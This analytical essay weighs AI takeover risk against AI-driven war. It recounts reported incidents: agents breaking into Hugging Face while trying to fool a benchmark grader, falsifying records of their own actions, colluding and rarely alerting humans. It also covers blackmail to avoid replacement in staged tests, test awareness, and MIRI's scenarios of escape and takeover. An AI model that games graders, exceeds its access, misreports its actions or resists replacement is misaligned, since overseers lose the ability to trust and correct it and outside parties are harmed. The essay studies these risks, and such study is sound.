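His critics reply that a failure can stay close to the task and still be disastrous. If a company tells an AI to maximise profits, the AI might remove the people who could restrain it because doing so would raise profits. They also argue that small differences in goals are harmless only while a system has little to gain from acting on them. Many employees sometimes put their careers ahead of their employer's interests, which would matter much more if the employer were about to hand one of them control of the company.

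The attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 provides evidence for both sides of this dispute. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. The evaluator METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them. That motive fits Barak's description because it concerned the task. But the collaboration weakens his inference that copies of a model can be trusted to check one another.

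OpenAI published its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company treats the problem as mostly ordinary when it isn't. Another reply to Barak was that models had told other copies to hide evidence of misbehaviour. He answered that people know about such cases because monitoring caught them, and that widespread collusion would have prevented this.

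Barak has said he would change his mind if he saw a model pursue the same long-term goal whether its instructions made it a worker, a monitor or anything else. He would also worry if developers replaced many separate copies that each had limited information with a single system that talked to everyone and remembered everything. Current failures may therefore be limited partly because of how companies use AI, and companies could change that for commercial reasons.

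### Whether people could stop it

A system that seeks power may fail to get it, but MIRI argues that a superintelligence would succeed. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to find ways to test less and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which work faster than large machines.

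Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike apply here too, because an AI couldn't rehearse a plan to overpower humanity. Carlsmith adds that AI can be better than any human without being able to do everything. It might still need money, computer chips, factories and human workers, and it would have to hide its use of them. Its opponents would have their own AI, and other misaligned systems might compete with it.

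MIRI replies that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to work. If it made ten independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 89 per cent. But the attempts might not be independent, because people who discovered one would look for the others. A patient system might do better to avoid fighting and make itself useful until people couldn't do without it.

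People would probably have some warning, since weaker systems would make clumsy attempts first. A frightening incident might lead governments to ban some kinds of AI, and countries have held back from technologies before, including human cloning. But Carlsmith sees several ways these warnings could fail. More capable systems would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so incidents might become rarer without the systems becoming any safer. If developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. People may also understand a danger without acting on it, as happened with climate change for decades after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

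This premise depends heavily on how quickly dangerous abilities develop. If they take many years, people will have time to learn from failures and build defences. If faster AI research compresses those years into months, people may get only one or two warnings. MIRI's case is strong for a system that thinks ten thousand times as fast as people, but weaker for the less powerful systems that would come first.

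### Why developers might deploy it anyway

Businesses have good reasons not to sell dangerous machines. If house-cleaning robots sometimes killed cats, few people would buy them. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. The developers of an AI that might kill everyone would also risk their own lives.

Carlsmith agrees that nobody is likely to release an obviously useless or hostile system, but he worries about one that behaves well in every test. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees far cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees don't care about humans, but in return for food and entertainment they will design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns. During a pandemic, many people would want to use them. Anyone who refused might lose to a rival who didn't. As people relied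 on the chimpanzees for more tasks, the animals would have more opportunities to take what they wanted.

A company that takes a small risk with everyone's lives may keep most of the profit, while the rest of the world bears most of the possible harm. The overall risk also grows with the number of developers. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a system that nobody could control, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

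Developers have begun to acknowledge the problem publicly. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). A company can therefore recognise the danger before a catastrophe, which gives some hope of restraint. But "for much longer" suggests that OpenAI thought it could continue at full speed for a while.

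### When it doesn't matter who wins

MIRI argues that a country that won the race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) wouldn't control it: "you don't thereby 'have' an ASI; rather, the ASI has you". A democracy that won would therefore be no safer than if a dictatorship had won.

This claim depends on how likely each country is to lose control of the AI it builds. Suppose a country values winning the race at 100 and a rival's victory at 20, provided the winner keeps control. An uncontrolled superintelligence is worth zero to both countries, whoever builds it. If both would certainly keep control, it matters a great deal who wins, because the difference is 80. If each has a 90 per cent chance of losing control, the expected difference falls to 8, and if loss of control is certain, it falls to zero.

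The claim that it doesn't matter who wins fails if one developer is much more likely than the other to keep control of its AI. If the country in the example had a 50 per cent chance of keeping control and its rival had only a 10 per cent chance, it would value its own victory at 50 and its rival's at only 2. So the claim is true only if nobody has a good chance of keeping control. Someone less pessimistic could hope that a careful developer would win, though a close race gives even that developer less time for precautions.

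The danger also depends on what an uncontrolled AI would do. Carlsmith notes that people who expect all highly intelligent beings to converge on good values might not regard human disempowerment as a catastrophe. MIRI counters that few possible goals would lead an AI to keep people alive. An indifferent superintelligence might harm people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, or remove them because they could build a rival AI. This argument assumes that training leaves the system's goals largely unrelated to human ones. A system that had absorbed some concern for people, even imperfectly, might leave them alive but without power.

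### Would AI systems trade or fight?

Even a system with hostile goals might prefer a deal to a war. Barnett relies on the same theory of war as Fearon, in which fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared. The theory doesn't assume they care about each other. Economists routinely model people and companies as entirely selfish, and they don't usually predict violence between them. Barnett asks why AI should be different. He says many people expect genetically enhanced humans to trade with ordinary ones, even if the enhanced humans become far more intelligent.

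MIRI rejects a related argument that people would stay useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading. A brilliant surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist. But people stopped using horses once they had cars, and sent surplus horses to the glue factory. A superintelligence could likewise build more computers instead of employing people. This is a good reply, but it only partly answers Barnett, because people, unlike horses, could negotiate and inflict serious losses in a war.

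In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from the same theory but thinks war would be a serious risk, partly because each side would find it hard to judge its chances. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how well an AI would fight. People and AI have never fought a war, and people may refuse to believe that machines could be serious opponents. As in the earlier dispute over land, if both sides are too confident of winning, there may be no deal that satisfies them both.

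AI power would also keep growing, so people would face the commitment problem of a declining state, which has reason to doubt that a rising rival will keep a deal once it is stronger. Some new abilities appear suddenly as developers train larger models, and AI that improved AI could bring even sharper jumps. The most obvious compromises would also shift the balance of power, because an AI would be weaker in the next negotiation if it accepted an off-switch and stronger if people let it improve itself.

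Goldstein's final concern is that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes hold back at obvious lines that each side expects the other to recognise, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. Examples are a coastline and the distinction between conventional and nuclear weapons. Such limits work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AI systems might have no cities or civilians that humans could agree to spare in exchange for their own, and AI data centres might be inside human cities.

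Goldstein uses a small game to show why each side's expectations about the other matter. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If q is the chance that the opponent will hold back, restraint is worth 0.4q on average and unlimited war is worth 0.1 + 0.2q. Restraint is therefore better only if q is above one half. Both sides would prefer a limited war, but each will hold back only if it thinks the other probably will too.

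Barnett accepts that a war is possible but not that it is the default. He points out that people are often irrational, yet most countries are at peace most of the time. It isn't clear why making one side more rational would lead to more wars. He also doubts that a conflict would pit all humans against all AI systems.

Whether Barnett's or Goldstein's argument is stronger depends partly on how quickly power shifts. In Fearon's model, two sides can bargain through a gradual change but may fight over an abrupt one. If AI systems gained power slowly, over decades, people could keep adjusting the terms, and Barnett's case would be fairly strong. If a system's chance of victory jumped within a year, Goldstein would probably be right that people couldn't trust its promises.

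Another question is whether anyone could enforce a deal between people and AI systems. If thousands of AI systems relied on courts and property rights in their dealings with one another, a system that robbed people might lose the trust of the rest. But critics of Barnett doubt that a society of AI systems would protect people who consumed a lot and produced almost nothing. Revolutionary governments have often taken property from classes they saw that way, such as landlords.

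The balance of power also matters. Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power, because a far more powerful AI might not negotiate with people, just as people don't negotiate with ants. Suppose AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 per cent of all resources. Any deal that both sides preferred to war would leave people with only 1 to 2 per cent of resources. That could still make everyone rich if the economy had grown enormously, but people would keep their share only as long as the AI systems allowed it. Even if Barnett is right that conquest would be unnecessary, people could lose control without a war.

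### What the power-shift view must deny

Supporters of the power-shift view can accept much of this argument, including that training sometimes produces the wrong goals, that power helps with most goals, and that companies will release systems they don't understand. They can even expect AI systems to steal money or attack networks. But to argue that human conflict is the greater danger, and not just the earlier one, they need good reasons to expect that people will usually correct such failures before they become permanent.

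Bounded misalignment would support the view that human conflict is the main danger, because a government can mostly direct an AI whose failures stay close to its assigned task. Slow progress would also support it by giving governments more time to find and repair faults. But slow progress also makes preventive war less likely, which weakens part of the case for conflict.

A government could use AI to dominate a nuclear-armed rival only if the AI could overcome some of the best-protected weapons in the world. Such AI might also be able to defeat its owner's defences, so the government would depend on it staying obedient. People who see human conflict as the main danger can avoid much of this problem by expecting AI that is strong enough to transform economies and armies but too weak to overpower everyone. That weaker AI could still help a ruler crush opposition at home, which doesn't require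 defeating another country's nuclear forces.

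## What AI systems have done against instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The attack provided a real case for the debate over whether AI systems would obey, which had until then relied mostly on theory and staged tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks asks an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. OpenAI intended each one to work alone and without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

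Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in an internal service that other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting there.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents near the end of their runs for risky experiments that could ruin the recruits' own chances of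 passing but might help the other agents.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, a database and some of the company's code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it released.

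OpenAI discovered all this only after an alert on 19 July, by which time agents were also gaining administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It had missed earlier chances. One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise what the agents' messages meant. They repaired the service, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and restarted the tests.

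A group of state attorneys general soon told OpenAI to preserve its records, and a House subcommittee asked for a briefing, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes. On 16 November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

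### What the agents were after

Current models write out reasoning before they act, which gives investigators some evidence of motive. The agents' reasoning shows that within hours of setting up the message board, they had already worked out how to calculate the flag that the test asked for, whatever the task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

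OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated, so the break-in did not raise any agent's score.

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Ninety-seven mentioned information about the grader or access to it as a reason for joining. Sixty-six mentioned a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 mentioned a wish to help other agents or the group. An AI system sorted these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully, so the smaller numbers in particular may be inaccurate.

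The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. When one agent asked whether it might email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, another vetoed this as manipulation, though it had found the stolen credentials itself. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

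They also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All of these looked like small trials of a technique. The agents wrote about fooling the grader and getting past automated security checks, and only very rarely about hiding from people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives but less so about the consequences, since a record falsified to fool a machine would also mislead a human reader.

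### How much the investigation can settle

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and an agreed list of seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run new experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report. The investigators mark some cuts and say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

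Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

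This makes it harder to rely on AI to supervise AI. The reviewer was too ready to accept the excuses it read, and that was enough for the supervision to fail without any hidden conspiracy. However, when OpenAI ran its current monitors over the old transcripts, they flagged the behaviour at a point more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved those monitors with hindsight, so they may do less well against new behaviour.

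### Incidents involving Anthropic's models

In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two agents it was evaluating, one running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had acted against real people and organisations without permission. The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue AI agents?* describes the most serious case, in which the Mythos 5 agent invented online identities, tried to deceive a software engineer and tried to slip malicious code into a project that anyone can use. The institute told Fortune (2026) that it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

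This case involved far fewer agents than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is more worrying in one respect, because the Mythos 5 agent chose a human as its target. The OpenAI agents seldom wrote about deceiving humans, and they turned down the plan to email one.

The Decoder, citing METR, reports that Anthropic has disclosed incidents in which its agents escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on tasks. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and PBS names Meta among those affected. These counts can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because companies run enormous numbers of agents, don't publish the totals, and find only the incidents they look for.

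### Staged tests, and models that recognise them

Researchers can calculate how often a behaviour occurs in an experiment because they know how many times they ran it. In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic described one such experiment to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The company gave its model Claude access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark (2025) called this an extreme experimental situation and said that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world.

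In a version of this experiment reported in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and three models from other companies did so in about 80 per cent. The designers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figures show what a model might do in that situation. They don't estimate how often an AI office assistant will blackmail its employer. All of these models are also well out of date.

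The same study asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 7 per cent where it concluded that it was being tested. Because the model's own conclusions determined the two groups, the runs may also have differed in other ways. Still, the result raises the concern that a model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test.

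In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models acted covertly, for example by lying or withholding information, across 26 evaluations. They then trained the models to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert action for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models remarked more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

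Developers now report on test awareness in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become better at recognising evaluations over the previous year. It also judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough for loss of control to occur. A few months later, some of OpenAI's agents were pursuing their own projects for days.

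Those agents recognized that they were in a test, but in trying to satisfy the examiner they still attacked a company that had nothing to do with it. Test awareness can therefore lead to harmful behavior as well as conceal it.

### Evidence that alignment work can succeed

The anti-scheming study suggests that developers can train away some bad behaviour, and AI may speed up that work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

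This is evidence for the optimists who expect each generation of AI to help align the next. It applies most directly to failures that have already been identified and can be measured, because the agents can then try many remedies and see which ones reduce the measured failure. Nobody had a measure for an agent joining hundreds of others in an attack on a third party until it happened. OpenAI has since built one, so agents may now be able to test remedies for that failure too. However, a method that works on a small model may not work on one that can detect that it is being measured.

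### An early form of the danger, or a badly designed test?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the July attack in *On the Loose* (2026) as an early case of AI that has "gone rogue", because the agents got into another company's network without any human knowing or approving. But it adds that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so the company could still switch them off. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Cotra had warned about loss of control for years before seeing the transcripts, which makes this reaction less surprising but doesn't make it wrong.

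In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security, disputes the label, saying that the AI treated the internet as one more obstacle between it and its goal and didn't go rogue "in the sci-fi sense". The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, not its moves, and recommends precautions that predate the incident.

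OpenAI's findings give this second reading considerable support. The company had given the models tasks that might have no solution, rewarded success, and switched off protections that its customers' models have. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

That is a large improvement, but with enough agents, some could still misbehave. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would misbehave in this way, a hundredfold reduction would lower the number from 1,000 to ten. Even that few could cause similar incidents, since one agent started the message board and one found the credentials.

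OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. The test may have triggered the behaviour, but the agents already tended to cheat. The test also explains the agents' early behaviour better than what they did later, when they gave up their own chances in order to help the group and collected access in case it proved useful.

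The two readings are closer than they sound, because the loss-of-control argument doesn't assume that AI hates people. Hundreds of agents sought access and resources for the sake of a test score, which is much better evidence of instrumental convergence than the game of hide and seek. The delay between late May and 19 July is some evidence for the argument's premise that people will fail to notice in time. The incident is no evidence that the result would be permanent, since Hugging Face locked the agents out and OpenAI shut them down. The agents' aim also stayed tied to the test, as Barak's idea of bounded misalignment would predict.

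Describing machines as going rogue can also excuse people too easily. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, complained to Fortune of a "shell game" in which designers, deployers and users all disclaim responsibility. California, by contrast, argues in its lawsuit that the attack was foreseeable. If the court agrees, OpenAI would be more culpable, but its agents would be just as dangerous.

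*Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, takes a position between the two. It argues that Anthropic's warnings deserve to be taken seriously, but not used as an excuse to entrench American AI companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. Clark's testimony shows why someone might worry that the warnings will be used this way. After describing the blackmail experiment, Clark told Congress that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". Thirteen months later, an American company lost track of its own agents for weeks. A person can accept that the danger is real and still doubt that it is a reason for the United States to race.

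The most direct test of these readings would be to give the same agents the same tasks and convince them that the flag alone earns full marks. The pursuit of a score would explain nearly all their behavior if they handed in the flag and stopped, but not if they went on gathering credentials. As long as OpenAI withholds the main model, researchers can only run this test on other models.

OpenAI now trains its models to stop and report when a task is broken. If attacks like this one become rare in settings unlike ExploitGym, even among more capable models, the badly designed test will look like the main cause. A fall in known incidents would be evidence of such a decline only if monitoring were good enough to catch agents that were trying to hide.

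The strongest evidence for the darker reading would be a model that has the same long-term goal in every role, which Barak says would change his mind. Agents that copied themselves to computers their developer doesn't control, or hid their actions specifically from people, would also support it. The Mythos 5 agent's use of false identities comes closest to such concealment. It matters whether that agent was also trying to raise a score, because a model that deceives people only to pass a test is easier to correct than one that deceives them for reasons nobody gave it.

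## Likelihood, timing and severity compared

The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July is evidence about whether AI will obey people. It can't show whether loss of control is a greater danger than human conflict, because that also depends on how likely each is, when it might happen and how much harm it would do. Experts have estimated all three, but few surveys have asked about both war and loss of control.

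### Surveys that separate the dangers

In 2020 the researchers Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100 per cent among six possible explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes them in plain terms:

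- A superintelligence appears suddenly and pursues goals that nobody has tested.
- Many AI systems behave well while it suits them, then pursue their real goals when something weakens human control.
- AI systems improve whatever is easy to measure, such as the number of reported crimes, while the things people care about get worse.
- Countries fight a war because of AI.
- People use AI to do something terrible, such as building a superweapon or making a dictatorship permanent.
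- Something else happens.

No explanation came out clearly ahead. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "something else" got 20 per cent. But the near-tie depends on how the survey divided the subject, because three of the five scenarios are forms of loss of control. The median respondent gave those three a combined 50 per cent. On average, respondents gave loss of control roughly 45 per cent, and war and misuse together roughly 30.

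Individual respondents disagreed much more than these figures suggest. For every scenario, at least one person thought it had a 70 per cent chance or more of being the explanation, yet 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario a chance of 5 per cent or less. The median respondent rated their own confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. People in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about misalignment. Each group may understand the dangers in its own field best, or it may overrate them.

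These answers are now mainly of historical interest, since respondents gave them two years before the release of ChatGPT. Even then, 69 per cent said they had come to think the sudden superintelligence scenario less likely since starting work in the field.

The most similar recent survey is much larger but addresses a different question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts answered in three rounds, and between rounds they could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe both if organisations took no new precautions and if organisations took practical, cost-effective ones.

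| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

The gaps between these risks are too small to support a ranking. The 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralization, for instance, runs from 12 to 25 per cent. The categories also combine dangers from both views. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures. "Competitive dynamics" covers companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. War between states over AI isn't a category of its own. Still, the experts surveyed took concentration of power about as seriously as misalignment, and 23.5 per cent named power centralization among their top three concerns,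 second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

The figures look alarming partly because the survey used a low threshold for catastrophe: either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, which some single hurricanes have exceeded. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

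Some experts reject the focus on rogue AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) includes selected answers from experts asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that the misconception is that the risk comes from rogue AI, when it comes from slow harms to society, including autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Because these answers are a selection, they don't show how common such opinions are.

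### Separate estimates of war and takeover

Another approach is to use an estimate of each danger from people who have studied it. For war, *Great power conflict*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from history. Great powers have fought each other about twice per century over the past 500 years, which implies a 2 per cent chance of war each year. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one such war in the next 80 years would be about 80 per cent.

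At the same rate, the world would have had only a 20 per cent chance of avoiding such a war for the 80 years since 1945. Nuclear weapons, trade and the spread of democracy may therefore have made great-power war rarer. But the world may also have been lucky, since a 20 per cent chance isn't tiny. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, and considers anything from 10 to 50 per cent reasonable.

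Estimates of AI takeover vary much more. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, but answers ranged from 5 to 95. In the discussion below the survey, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent.

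Most people who attend such a summit have already decided that the risk is worth devoting their careers to. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and estimated that those invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which also included people outside the field, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. Even among these forecasters, excluding those who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

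Estimates from well-known people don't help much in judging how likely the dangers are. Axios lists figures of 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, around 20 from Elon Musk and 99.99 from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but some people who give such figures mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave 10 to 20 per cent and said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found no expert consensus on how likely loss of control is. Some experts consider it implausible in the next several years and others likely.

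### Why the estimates can't simply be compared

The estimates of one in three for war and one in four for takeover can't be compared directly, because the first runs to about 2050 and the second to 2100. If the chance of war were the same every year, one in three over 30 years would mean about 13 per cent over ten years, much lower than Shlegeris's 35 per cent for a takeover in that time. But if the chance of takeover were also constant, 25 per cent by 2100 would mean only about 4 per cent in the next ten years. Whether war or takeover is likelier therefore depends on whose estimate of takeover we use and how we spread it over time. A constant rate is also a poor assumption for AI, whose abilities are changing quickly.

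The estimates also cover different causes. The one-in-three figure includes every great-power war, even one over Taiwan that would have happened without AI. If AI were the main cause of a third of such wars, the ten-year figure would fall from 13 per cent to about 4. Nobody knows the right fraction, and Burdette and Demelash's reasoning suggests that it may be small. The survey of AI safety leaders has a similar problem, because its question about extinction and disempowerment didn't mention AI. One respondent said that most of their probability came from the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. The supposed estimate of AI takeover therefore includes some risk of war.

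Severity varies most of all, because either danger could turn out to be minor or catastrophic. A war between great powers could be a short naval battle or a nuclear exchange. 80,000 Hours notes that few wars cause more than a million casualties and expects the next great-power war to be smaller than that. It puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent. Loss of control could also be minor, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It is therefore unfair to compare a minor or average case of one danger with the worst case of the other.

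The evidence on timing is a little clearer. A war caused by misjudgement could happen with today's AI, and a preventive war could start before anyone had built AGI, while a takeover needs more capable systems. But the risks of war and takeover might not arrive far apart. In the survey of AI safety leaders, the median respondent gave AGI an even chance of existing by 2033. The survey set a high bar, defining AGI as AI that could do more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. If an intelligence explosion followed, systems capable of a takeover might appear within a year or two of when governments are most tempted to attack. The claim that war comes sooner matters more if the gap lasts decades, because people would then have to survive a long rivalry before they faced the risk of a takeover.

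### When the likelier danger does less harm

Comparing expected harm requires some idea of how many people a takeover would kill. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, gives a rough answer in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He accepts that a completely indifferent AI would probably kill everyone. But he estimates that keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use, so even a very weak wish to spare them might be enough. The AI might have acquired such a wish in training, or other beings might offer it something in exchange for sparing people.

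Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after an AI takeover at about 25 per cent. People could also die in the struggle, especially if the AI was too weak to win without killing many of them. He expects about 35 per cent of people to die, on average, if humanity survives. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. A reader objected that there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would care about people even slightly, which would make the expected death toll much higher. Greenblatt describes the topic as very speculative.

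Suppose that a war caused by AI has a 20 per cent chance and would kill 3 per cent of humanity, about the share that died in the Second World War, and that an AI takeover has a 2 per cent chance and would kill half of humanity. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is 48 million from war (0.20 × 0.03 × 8 billion) and 80 million from a takeover (0.02 × 0.5 × 8 billion). In this example, war is ten times as likely, but a takeover causes more expected deaths because it would be about 17 times as deadly.

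Modest changes to these invented figures reverse the order.

| Change to the example | Expected deaths from war | Expected deaths from takeover | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 million | 80 million | Takeover |
| War kills 10% of humanity | 160 million | 80 million | War |
| Takeover kills 20% of humanity | 48 million | 32 million | War |
| Takeover has a 1% chance | 48 million | 40 million | War |
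| Takeover kills everyone | 48 million | 160 million | Takeover |

Every change in the table is smaller than the disagreement among experts. By choosing plausible numbers, someone can therefore show that either danger has the higher expected death toll, and nobody has good enough evidence to rule those numbers out.

The comparison changes again if we count the generations that would never be born, because extinction then matters far more than any other outcome. In the example, a takeover has a 2 per cent chance of happening and, on Greenblatt's estimate, a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction if it did, so it contributes a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction. The figures from 80,000 Hours give a rough equivalent for war, a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the chance of a great-power war stayed at one in three every 30 years, the chance of at least one in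 a century would be about 74 per cent. Between about 0.07 and 2.7 per cent of the cases with a war would then have to end in existential catastrophe to produce that level of risk.

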